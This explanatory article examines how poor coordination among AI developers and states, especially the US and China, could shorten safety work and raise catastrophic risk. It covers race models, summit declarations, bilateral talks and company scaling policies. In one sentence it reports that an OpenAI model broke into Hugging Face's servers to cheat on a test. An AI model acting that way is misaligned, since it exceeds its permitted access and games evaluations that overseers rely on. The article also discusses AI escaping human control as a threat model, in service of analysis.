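# Insufficient global coordination on AI as a source of catastrophic risk

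## Why would a failure to coordinate make AI more dangerous?

A handful of companies, chiefly in the United States and China, build most frontier AI models, which are the most capable models at a given time. Many AI researchers, and the heads of several of those companies, think that a later model could escape human control with catastrophic results, and that preventing this will take much research and testing. Insufficient global coordination is one reason that work might not get the time it needs. Companies and states that would all prefer a slower pace fail to agree on one, so each continues at its current speed.

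The phrase "insufficient global coordination" comes from *The Main Sources of AI Risk?*, a list that the computer engineer Wei Dai posted in 2019 on LessWrong, an online forum where the dangers of AI are a major topic. The first item is "Insufficient time/resources for AI safety", which Dai says could be caused by, for example, an intelligence explosion or an AI race. The second is "Insufficient global coordination, leading to the above".

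Poor coordination is therefore a cause of the first item, a shortage of time for safety work. It is not a further way for an AI system to go wrong, as a badly specified goal or a coding error would be (both have entries of their own). Dai warned that "some of the items are subcategories or causes of others" and suggested that somebody might eventually draw the list as a graph. In such a graph, one arrow would run from poor coordination to the shortage of time, and others from that shortage to the technical failures that more work might have caught. An intelligence explosion could also cause the shortage. AI systems would design and build their own more capable successors (recursive self-improvement) faster than people can check the results, so even a single developer with no rivals could run out of time.

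*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) applies Dai's link to the present contest between the United States and China. A race to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans at nearly all mental work, would probably leave less time and fewer resources for safety research. The race would also make it harder for the two countries to do the essential part of that research together.

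### A race in which safety costs speed

The standard formal treatment, which predates Dai's list, is *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). In its model, n teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random from the range 0 to μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete precautions). Safety slows a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The chance of disaster then depends only on the winner's level of safety. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

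A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0, a team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The variable μ measures how much more skill matters than corner-cutting in determining who wins. When μ is small, a team can win by dropping its precautions.

Suppose first that no team knows any capability, even its own. A team that trims its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning rather than losing is worth s × e to it. Against this, it wins 1/n of the time anyway, and in those cases it now runs an extra risk of ε. The gain and the loss balance at s = μ/(en). That is the Nash equilibrium, the point at which no team does better by changing its choice alone. The chance of disaster follows for each state of knowledge:

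- If no team knows any capability, it is 1 − μ/(en), falling to zero once μ reaches en.
- If each team knows only its own capability, write k for en − e + 1. The chance is 1 − μn/((n + 1)k) while μ is below k, and kⁿ/((n + 1)μⁿ) from there on.
- If every team knows every capability, the leader needs only enough speed to deter the runner-up, and sets its safety at its lead divided by e (or at 1, if the lead exceeds e). The chance is 1 − μ/(e(n + 1)) while μ is below e. Above that, one adds (μ − e)ⁿ⁺¹/(e(n + 1)μⁿ).

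Setting μ at 2 and working the formulas through gives a feel for the sizes.

| Teams and enmity | No knowledge | Own capability only | All capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More enmity between teams always makes disaster more likely, and more teams usually do too. The exception is when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a great deal, because only weak teams then cut corners on safety, and a weak team seldom wins in a large field. The risk is always lowest when teams don't know anyone's capability, including their own, because a leader that can see a close rival has a reason to cut corners. Knowing every team's capability can be more or less dangerous than each team knowing only its own, and it can be safer when enmity is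 low and skill matters little.

None of this measures the real danger, but it does show that competition alone can make teams reckless even when they all want to avoid disaster. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) turned a similar race into a laboratory game in which the unsafe move earns more in every round, whatever the other player does. Two players who are always safe earn 59 in total. Two who are always unsafe earn, on average, 68 multiplied by their chance of avoiding an accident, so both are worse off than if they had played safe once the accumulated risk passes about 13 percent. The main finding was that players chose the unsafe move when they were behind.

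### Two games that look alike

A smaller example, with made-up numbers, shows how the parties' beliefs affect their choices. Two developers each choose to go slowly or to race. If there is no disaster, the winner gets 10 and the loser 2. If there is one, both get 0. A lone racer always beats a slow rival, but if both make the same choice, each has an even chance of winning and gets 6 on average when disaster is avoided. The chance of avoiding disaster is 0.95 if both go slowly, 0.7 if one races and 0.6 if both do. In the last column, it is still 0.95 if both go slowly, but drops to 0.5 if one races and 0.4 if both do.

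| Developer | Rival | Payoff, lower danger | Payoff, higher danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | Slow | 0.95 × 6 = 5.7 | 0.95 × 6 = 5.7 |
| Races | Slow | 0.7 × 10 = 7.0 | 0.5 × 10 = 5.0 |
| Slow | Races | 0.7 × 2 = 1.4 | 0.5 × 2 = 1.0 |
| Races | Races | 0.6 × 6 = 3.6 | 0.4 × 6 = 2.4 |

At the lower danger, each side does better by racing, whether its rival goes slowly (7.0 for racing against 5.7 for going slowly) or races (3.6 against 1.4). This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both sides race and get 3.6 each, though both would get 5.7 if they went slowly. At the higher danger, going slowly is the best reply to a slow rival (5.7 against 5.0), but racing is still the best reply to a racer (2.4 against 1.0). This is an assurance game, in which each side wants to cooperate if it trusts the other to do the same. The prisoner's dilemma becomes an assurance game when the chance of avoiding disaster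 with one racer falls below 0.57.

Nobody knows the true odds of a catastrophe, so developers act on their own estimates. Two developers who underestimate the danger will play a prisoner's dilemma even if the true odds would have made cooperation easy. Resolving a prisoner's dilemma requires penalties large enough to change the payoffs, whereas resolving an assurance game mainly requires trust, which developers could gain by verifying that the others are keeping an agreement.

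Authors disagree about whether a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people at all kinds of tasks) is inevitable, largely because they assume different payoffs. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) derives a prisoner's dilemma between states by defining a state's security as its own AI capability minus some multiple of its rival's. A state that pauses alone then becomes less secure, but the definition omits disasters that strike both states. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, argue that states don't actually face a prisoner's dilemma. They hold that the prize for winning may be smaller than advocates of racing suppose, and that one state's decision to race makes its opponents more likely to race.

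*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models a catastrophe that would harm both states and calculates how severe it must be to change whether they race. Each of two states either pauses or races, and a state that wins by racing has a 15 percent risk of causing a catastrophe. C is the harm from that catastrophe relative to the value of a safe win. For two equally capable states in a winner-takes-all contest, with little doubt about what it takes to build superintelligence, racing is the only stable outcome when C is below about 1.6. Between 1.6 and about 8.9, the states face an assurance game, in which each does best to pause if the other pauses and to race if the other races. Above 8.9, each would pause whatever the other did. Doubling the model's measure of technological uncertainty lowers the two thresholds to about 0.8 and 2.2. If one state is well ahead,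 the leader may pause while the laggard races to catch up.

Roussel and colleagues think governments' estimates of C have been rising, and cite open letters, opinion polls and official declarations since 2023. These are weak evidence of the figure a head of government would act on. Two of the seven authors also belong to the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence.

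*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models the race over time. At every moment, each of two firms chooses a speed between 0 and 1, while a safety threshold advances at a steady rate g. Once the leading firm's capability passes the threshold, both firms face a risk of disaster that can grow as the leader moves further past it. A firm's own progress raises its profits at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at rate β. Fudenberg and Koh compare two simple strategies, racing and pacing, where pacing means deliberately controlling the speed of development. Racing is the only equilibrium of the two if the overall hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β), and pacing is the only one if the hazard is above (1 − g)α. Between those values, both are possible.

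In one worked case, α is 2, β is 1 and g is one half, which puts the cutoffs at 0.5 and 1. The hazard is 0.9, between the two. Both firms would be better off if both slowed down. Yet a leader that slows down alone, against a rival that never will, earns 0.3396, while racing at once would have earned it 0.3448. That small difference is enough to make racing the better choice for the leader. AI companies describe much the same problem when they say they cannot slow down alone.

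Fudenberg and Koh reach nearly the opposite conclusion from Armstrong and colleagues about the value of information. In their middle range, pacing holds only if rivals can see each other's progress soon enough, because a firm that hides its internal models can build a lasting lead before anyone reacts. Much of the disagreement comes from different assumptions about whether developers can respond to each other. Armstrong's teams choose once and cannot respond to what they learn, except by gambling. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can sprint in response to a rival's sprint, and that prospect deters the rival from sprinting first. Real developers can watch and respond, so the later model seems the better guide on this point, at least where the danger is neither trivial nor overwhelming.

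### Does more time mean more safety?

Dai's link also holds only if extra time is useful. Fudenberg and Koh assume it is, since their safety threshold keeps advancing during a pause (a temporary stop to building more capable AI). Others doubt that a delay would be so productive.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers to warn of extinction from AI, argues that joint restraint among the leading developers only postpones the deadline for making AI safe, because suitable chips are everywhere and algorithms keep improving. He estimates that two years after the first developer becomes able to destroy the world, five more will be able to, followed by ever weaker groups. In his view, restraint would remove the deadline only if hardware and software progress both stopped completely worldwide.

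LessWrong readers replied that AGI could still be delayed even if somebody will eventually build it, and that the delay would have value. They argued that persuading even one group to slow down might gain years, because few groups are in the lead and researchers have missed simple, important ideas for decades. They conceded that those years would help little if nobody spent them on safety. Yudkowsky concludes that coordination must reach much further. In a 2025 book, he and Nate Soares call for a global ban that also covers computing infrastructure and research into better algorithms, as Bostrom (2026) recounts in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*.

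A pause might even do harm. Suppose developers stop training larger models while algorithms keep improving and chips keep getting better and more numerous. When the pause ends, someone could put all the unused compute (the chips and processing power for training and running AI) to work at once. Bostrom includes this overhang in a long list of ways a pause could backfire. Progress would then come in a sudden jump, which is more dangerous than a steady climb, and society would have missed the chance to get used to weaker systems first. The size of the jump depends on what the pause covers. Limiting chips and algorithms as well as training would shrink the overhang, but it would require a far more intrusive agreement. A long ban on training would presumably also weaken the case for buying so many chips.

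*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) likewise lists a hardware overhang among the things that could raise the risk, but its rough estimate still favours delay. It guesses that a superintelligence built immediately would carry a 50 percent risk of existential catastrophe, and that each year of safety research removes about one percentage point. Natural hazards such as asteroids and supervolcanoes add only about 0.0001 points a year, and nuclear war and climate change add not much more. Only other new technologies, especially engineered pathogens, could plausibly add as much risk as delay removes. The whole result depends on the one-point figure, which is a guess.

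Bostrom's paper makes the most developed case against long delay. He compares superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal illness, because about 170,000 people die every day and a successful superintelligence might cure ageing. If people now have 40 years left on average and would have 1,400 after a successful launch, launching at once lengthens life expectancy as long as the risk of killing everyone is below 97 percent. Waiting is worthwhile only while the risk falls fast enough to make up for the deaths in the meantime. If safety research cuts the remaining risk by a tenth each year, the best wait under his basic formula is zero at a starting risk of 5 percent, about eight months at 20 percent and a little over nine years at 50 percent. In the last two cases, the launch comes when the risk is still about 19 percent.

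That last figure depends heavily on whose interests count. Bostrom counts only people now alive and leaves out the future generations that extinction would prevent. In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström calls the accelerationism he reads in the paper abhorrent in present circumstances. In the forum discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a reader objected that ordinary people also want the world not to end, and Bostrom answered that his standpoint may be one part of a fuller moral view. Another reader pointed out that the same arithmetic would justify killing 97 percent of humanity to give the remaining 3 percent their 1,400 years.

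The paper's own argument still leaves a role for coordination. Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest once the dangerous system exists and researchers can test it, so his models often favour a short pause at that stage, lasting months or a few years. His motto is "swift to harbor, slow to berth". A developer can take such a pause alone only if it has a lead over its rivals, and Bostrom puts current leads at a few months. If the American and Chinese projects reach that stage at about the same time, he suggests, both might suspend large training runs for a fixed period, perhaps with inspectors to confirm that the biggest computing centres are idle. They would have to coordinate this pause when racing would be most tempting.

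### Does coordination get harder with time?

If the time for restraint is still to come, it matters whether agreement will be easier by then. A LessWrong contributor asked this in 2019 and listed considerations on both sides. Coordination would get harder as compute became cheaper and the number of capable developers grew. (Dai's list has a separate entry for compute that is too cheap.) It would get easier if more people accepted that AI could be catastrophic, and if there were better ways to monitor developers. Better security would also help, because a developer that waits needs to know that nobody will steal its work.

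Compute has become cheaper per calculation, but frontier models use so much more of it that only a few groups can compete at the frontier. Roussel and colleagues cite the immense concentration of computing infrastructure and talent to justify a model with only two states. Cheaper chips do more to help the groups behind the leaders, who can reproduce older capabilities at falling cost. Still, the number of serious contenders has grown. The 2019 contributor was fairly confident that DeepMind would build AGI if it came within a year, whereas Bostrom now finds it unclear who is ahead.

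Acceptance of the risk has advanced most. In 2019, taking the risk seriously was a respectable minority opinion. By September 2026, Fudenberg and Koh report, Anthropic's chief executive was calling for frontier AI development to be paced, and the heads of other leading American AI firms had voiced support. In the two-developer example, these executives have lowered their estimate of the chance of surviving a race, which is the change that turns a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game. Monitoring has advanced less. Outside evaluators such as METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, have begun to examine what companies run internally, but Fudenberg and Koh still treat the gap between private and public models as an obstacle to pacing.

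## What have governments agreed, and what has stopped them from agreeing more?

Governments have been negotiating over the dangers of frontier AI since 2023. By December 2026 they had produced four summit declarations, one treaty, two UN bodies and a plan for the United States and China to warn each other about AI incidents, but none of these obliges anyone to build frontier AI more slowly.

### Four summits

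Britain hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed its declaration, as did the EU. *As the West mulls slowing AI down, will China follow suit* (Hajdari, 2026) describes the declaration as the world's first international agreement on AI safety. The signatories accepted that the most capable models could do "serious, even catastrophic, harm" through misuse or loss of control. They promised to study the dangers together but took on no legal duties. The summit's most lasting result was probably an international scientific report on AI safety.

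At the Seoul summit in May 2024, the hosts added innovation and inclusiveness to the agenda. Leaders of ten countries and the EU signed one declaration, and ministers from 27 countries and the EU signed another. The ministers said they would set thresholds by the next summit beyond which a model's risks would be severe unless its developer took precautions. No other summit has come as close to defining a point at which developers should stop. China took part but signed neither declaration. Sixteen companies made separate safety commitments.

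The statement that governments issued at the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, contained no thresholds. France had renamed the event the AI Action Summit and devoted much of it to investment, jobs and energy. About sixty countries and organisations, including China, signed the statement, which called for "inclusive and sustainable" AI. The United States and Britain refused, for nearly opposite reasons. The British government said the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did too little about national security. Vice-President JD Vance gave the plainest account of the American objections, telling the summit that he had come to talk about AI's opportunities, not its safety, and that excessive regulation could kill the industry.

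Both countries signed again at the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026, along with China and more than eighty others. The declaration is entirely voluntary and mostly concerns economic growth and wider access to AI, especially for developing countries. Switzerland plans to host the next summit in Geneva in 2027.

The number of signatories has risen since Seoul, partly because more were invited, but the commitments on safety have become weaker. The summits have no permanent staff or follow-up procedure, so each host chooses a new theme and can drop its predecessor's unfinished work, as France did with the Seoul thresholds.

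### A treaty with large exceptions

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, produced the only binding international treaty devoted to AI. Its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence opened for signature in September 2024, and the United States, Britain and the EU signed on the first day. Parties must make sure that AI systems respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law throughout their lifecycle. They must also assess and reduce risks, and offer remedies to people whose rights a system violates. Each party must consider whether certain uses call for a moratorium or a ban, but the decision is its own.

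The treaty's exceptions matter more for frontier AI than its duties do. The treaty does not cover national defence, and a party need not apply it to activities that protect its national security. Public bodies and companies acting for them must comply, but for all other companies a government may choose between applying the treaty's obligations and taking "other appropriate measures". The treaty also excludes most research and development on systems that are not yet available for use. A model could therefore escape its developer's control during training or internal testing, before most of the treaty's duties applied to it.

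China has not signed the convention, and signing alone does not bind a country to its terms. The convention takes effect only after five ratifications, including at least three by Council of Europe members, and no signatory had ratified it a year after it opened for signature.

### The UN and China's alternative

In 2025 the UN General Assembly created two bodies, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) describes how both began work. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa chair the 40-member panel. In its first report, in July 2026, the panel warned that by the time evidence of a danger is clear, it may be too late to act. But the chairs declined to recommend any policies because they thought doing so would politicise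 the evidence.

All 193 member states could take part in the first Global Dialogue, in Geneva that month. The second will be in New York in May 2027, and the General Assembly has not yet authorised a third. This timetable is slow compared with the pace of AI progress in the panel's figures. The panel reported that the length of software tasks AI agents can handle doubles every four to seven months. If that continues, the length will grow roughly three- to sixfold between the two meetings.

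The UN can't compel its members to do anything, and it works by consensus. Chatham House, a London institute for international affairs, warns that such negotiations tend to settle on whatever the least willing country will accept. Many governments also want help to develop and use AI, rather than restraint. In the more than 1,500 written submissions that the Dialogue's organisers collected beforehand, governments were the only group to put this kind of capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. This suggests that the rivalry between Washington and Beijing is only part of the problem, because a government that fears being left without AI has little reason to use its influence to slow AI down.

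China has appealed to that fear. On 17 July 2026 President Xi Jinping launched the World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai. Hajdari lists Russia, Brazil, Indonesia and Pakistan among its 29 founding members, and reports that Xi promised developing countries 5,000 AI training places over five years. The United States, Britain and the EU did not join. The organisation might one day set common rules for its members, but China is the only member with companies near the frontier, so those rules could not stop a race between Chinese and American developers.

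The United States has built groups of its own. Its Pax Silica initiative, which aims to secure supplies of chips and minerals, had 24 signatories by the summer. In November the United States and nine partners, including Britain, India and Japan, signed a declaration on protecting sensitive AI technology (Combs, 2026, *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology*). A Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman responded that AI is the common wealth of humanity and that countries should not form closed, exclusive circles around it (Zeng, 2026, *Foreign Ministry: The Two Sides Remain in Contact on the Leaders' Meeting*).

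### The American and Chinese talks of 2026

Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met three times between May and November. The first meeting, in Beijing in May, led to a joint Board of Trade. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, also credits the May and September meetings with better communication about AI risks. The detailed work on AI took place in September.

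On 20 September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York and proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents that threaten national security. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the two sides kept American restrictions on chip exports out of the discussion. China's commerce ministry called this the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Diplomats from the Biden administration had already discussed AI with Chinese counterparts in Geneva in May 2024, and that November Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

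Xi then visited Washington, and both governments announced a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com staff, 2026) presents the two announcements side by side, and they are nearly identical, except that the White House wrote "Super Intelligence" wherever China wrote "AI". Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence" and uses "Super Intelligence" for AI in general, so the Super Intelligence Dialogue is not specifically about machines that outperform humans. The White House expected the next exchange "by November 2026", and China expected it "in November 2026".

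Some people compared the channel to the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow. But *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) pointed out that nobody had said which incidents would be serious enough to justify using it, or what each side would tell the other. Two months later, EconoTimes (2026), in *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November*, added that the governments had not said who would staff it or what would follow an alert. In July it emerged that an OpenAI model had broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to cheat on a test. The published terms do not make clear whether Washington would have to report such an event to Beijing, or how soon.

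Chinese negotiators seem to have been aware of the gaps. One told Yuyuan Tantian, a Chinese state-media commentary account, that the two countries planned to take up specific problems in November. Yuyuan Tantian's *What Will the US-China AI Dialogue in November Discuss?* suggests first defining a "major risk" and a serious loss of control. The negotiators would then agree on which incidents to report, how quickly and with what information, and on what should happen if a country failed to report one.

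American officials gave different impressions of how far AI talks with China had got. On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Bessent told the National Committee on US-China Relations that the two countries had begun a new round of dialogue and were setting up a direct channel for prompt warnings, according to Sputnik's *US Treasury Secretary: The US and China Start a New Round of AI Dialogue* (2026). IANS's *US-China AI talks still unfinished, says Rubio* (2026) reports that Secretary of State Marco Rubio told reporters the same day that there had been technical-level conversations but there was nothing to announce, and called the matter "a work in progress". Both statements can be true if officials were still designing the channel.

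Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for closer coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control, but it doesn't mention the dialogue or the incident channel. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Trump told the wider summit he opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI.

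The one new result came out the next day, when Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. This agreement is broader than the 2024 understanding on nuclear weapons, but it is vague. A human could be "involved" by approving a list of targets in seconds. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side has explained how the agreement will work.

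It is unclear whether the November dialogue took place. Writing in Caixin on 24 November, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri still described it as scheduled for that month (*What Should the US-China AI Dialogue Discuss Next?*, 2026). No meeting seems to have been announced by 5 December, although officials may have met privately. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in December at the G20 summit of large economies in Miami. None of the accounts of their 2026 meetings describes either country committing to slow its AI development.

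### Would China refuse to pause?

Bessent had explained on 8 September why he thought such a commitment was impossible: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." This is the most common American objection to slowing down.

China's conduct gives this view some support. Hajdari found no sign in July that Beijing wanted to slow down, even as more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies were asking the US government to help pace the industry. In his Shanghai speech, Xi praised open-source AI, which anyone can download and modify. Publishing models this way makes a later pause harder to enforce, because developers everywhere can keep improving them.

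Chinese officials say they want to cooperate on safety. In September a foreign ministry spokesman said China was willing to keep talking to the United States about AI but wanted the UN to be the main channel for governing it, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). Neither he nor Xi offered to slow down or ruled it out. No account of the year's talks mentions an American proposal for a joint pause, so as far as the public record shows, Bessent was predicting China's response to an offer that nobody has made.

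The prediction is more plausible if the United States stopped alone, because China would then have an obvious chance to catch up. Whether China would also refuse an agreement that bound both countries depends on which game the two are playing. In a prisoner's dilemma, Bessent would be right unless the agreement came with penalties. In an assurance game, American officials who announce that they cannot pause would strengthen the expectation that keeps China racing.

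How much the United States would lose by pausing depends on the size of its lead, which looks small by some measures and large by others. Hajdari cites Stanford University's AI Index, which in March 2026 put the best American model only 2.7 percent ahead of the best Chinese one. Both countries have released stronger models since. The gap in computing power is much wider. According to the UN panel's report, the United States has about 75 percent of the capacity of the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China has about 15 percent. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in November 2026 that Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest AI data centres, has about 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. The panel's figures are the better guide to national totals because Epoch's estimate compares only two sites.

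The objection is strong against a long American pause but weaker against a short one. Chinese developers have evidently stayed close to the frontier with far less compute, and they could probably catch up if American companies stopped for a year or two. They seem less likely to build a decisive lead during a pause of a few months, because they would have to push beyond the frontier with a fraction of their rivals' chips.

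The same lead gives China a reason to be wary of a joint pause, which would keep it in second place. Washington could offer to relax its chip restrictions in return for Chinese restraint, but the negotiators in New York had set that subject aside. Verifying compliance is another obstacle. Chatham House argues that China cannot accept inspections that give outsiders access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or to the company's training methods. It also argues that the United States has no incentive to limit its companies by treaty when it could regulate them at home. Draft treaties to halt AI have to address both positions.

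### Before or after a crisis

Chatham House concludes that a durable system of rules may emerge only in response to a crisis, once doing nothing is clearly worse than coordinating. The Cuban missile crisis is a precedent. It brought the United States and the Soviet Union close to nuclear war in 1962, and the next year they set up a hotline and signed a partial ban on nuclear tests. Waiting for an AI equivalent is dangerous because the first serious loss of control might leave no one able to negotiate. A smaller, survivable incident might still fail to persuade governments, particularly if they disagreed about its cause.

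Before the September agreement, Chatham House wrote that competition between the United States and China had brought global discussions to a standstill. That now looks slightly too bleak. Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, report that experts see room for the two countries to cooperate on cybersecurity and crisis management, where both are vulnerable, despite deep mistrust and American accusations of AI theft. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, argue that Washington and Beijing should start talking regularly now. Officials who already know whom to call would have a better chance of containing an incident and agreeing on what had happened. Yuyuan Tantian, a state-media account, goes further and describes both governments as willing to cooperate, though it has reasons to present China that way.

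An incident channel helps only after something has gone wrong, so Abiri proposes that the dialogue next address what developers must do before they release a powerful system. China already requires its companies to pass a government review of safety and content before release, according to Hajdari, although the rules do not cover later changes to a model. In the United States, an executive order of June 2026 invites developers to give the government up to 30 days' access before release but, as Tanner and colleagues note, expressly rules out making this a condition of release.

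## Why have AI companies not slowed down together?

Since the summer of 2026, the heads of leading AI companies have said that frontier AI may need to advance more slowly, and OpenAI and Anthropic have briefly held back some of their work. No two companies have announced an agreement to slow down together. The main reason is rivalry, which puts each company in something like a prisoner's dilemma. Competition law may also forbid the kind of agreement that would resolve it.

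### Two early attempts

In March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. The letter asked all AI developers to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and to spend the time writing shared safety rules that outside experts would audit. It called on governments to impose a moratorium if developers did not act quickly. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk.

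No leading developer paused after the March 2023 open letter "Pause Giant AI Experiments" called for a halt of at least six months to training systems more powerful than GPT-4. Google announced in May that it was training Gemini, its next major model, and in July Elon Musk, who had signed the letter, launched his own AI company, xAI. The limit would have mostly affected OpenAI, because no other company had shown a model as capable as GPT-4, and OpenAI's rivals could have used the six months to catch up. The signatories also wanted the pause to be verifiable, but nobody had worked out how to verify it.

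Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, still thinks that slowing down in 2023 would have made little sense. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he argues that researchers could not have used the extra months well, because the models of that time could neither act coherently in the world nor deceive anyone to a significant degree. He compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. He believes that an extra year or two would now greatly reduce the risk, because researchers can learn much more from current models.

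The second attempt came at the Seoul summit in May 2024, where sixteen companies, including China's Zhipu AI, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit of February 2025 and to define in it the thresholds beyond which a model's risks would be intolerable. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if the company could not keep the risks below those thresholds. But every company chose its own thresholds, so one could stop while a rival with an equally dangerous model continued.

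*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (METR, 2025) counted twelve companies with published safety frameworks, ten of which were among the sixteen original signatories of the Seoul commitments. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria based on risk management in safety-critical industries, and gave them scores from 8 to 35 percent. Nearly all the frameworks lacked a defined level of capability at which the company would pause development, even though defining one was a central part of what the companies had promised in Seoul.

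### Safety policies that depend on rivals

Anthropic published the first such framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) kept that commitment.

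Anthropic gave up its promise to pause dangerous AI development in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in February 2026. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, repeats the company's reasoning that if one developer pauses while others go ahead without strong protections, the least careful developers set the pace and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, as saying it had not seemed sensible to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". In the forum post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the employee who led the rewrite pointed out that earlier versions had also let Anthropic revise key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. The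 employee also accepted that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself to pause alone.

Version 3.4 contains two promises to delay, both concerning "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace Anthropic's entire research staff at a competitive cost or double the pace of AI progress. If Anthropic has such a model and clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can already make that argument, it will delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs. Neither promise covers the most likely case, in which several companies are close together and at least one is careless. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing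 in other circumstances too.

In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI said that if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". It would first have to confirm rigorously that this had happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully raise the overall risk. It would also have to announce the change and remain more protective than the rival. Google DeepMind, in the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, recommends some protections for the whole industry and says its own adoption of them may depend on whether others adopt them.

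These clauses matter most when a company does not know how careful its rivals are. OpenAI then keeps its safeguards, because it has not proved that anyone else has dropped theirs, while Anthropic has no duty to delay. In all three frameworks, one careless developer can weaken the others' commitments, but a careful one does not oblige anyone else to stop.

### Two appeals in 2026

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published on 4 June 2026, describes how far the company has automated its own work. By May, its Claude models were writing more than 80 percent of the code added to its codebase. The typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024, although Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. The company concluded that recursive self-improvement could arrive sooner than most institutions are prepared for.

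Anthropic said that if developers had reliable ways to check on each other, "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause", provided that others at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. Several well-resourced labs in several countries would have to stop under the same conditions, and they would need rules for what starts a pause, what ends it and who decides. A lab could pause alone immediately, but Anthropic argued that this would mainly change who was in front. This is how a player reasons in an assurance game, where each player prefers to cooperate if the others will too. The statement is weaker than a promise, since Anthropic only "expects" to pause and nobody can yet meet its condition.

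On 28 July, employees of several rival companies published a joint statement, "Pacing the Frontier". They asked only that the US government support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. They described each company and country as under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration" (Communicate Online, *AI leaders urge US government to prepare safeguards as automation accelerates*). The statement does not call for a pause (The Decoder, *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*). Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many signatories, said they wanted the option of slowing down later (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

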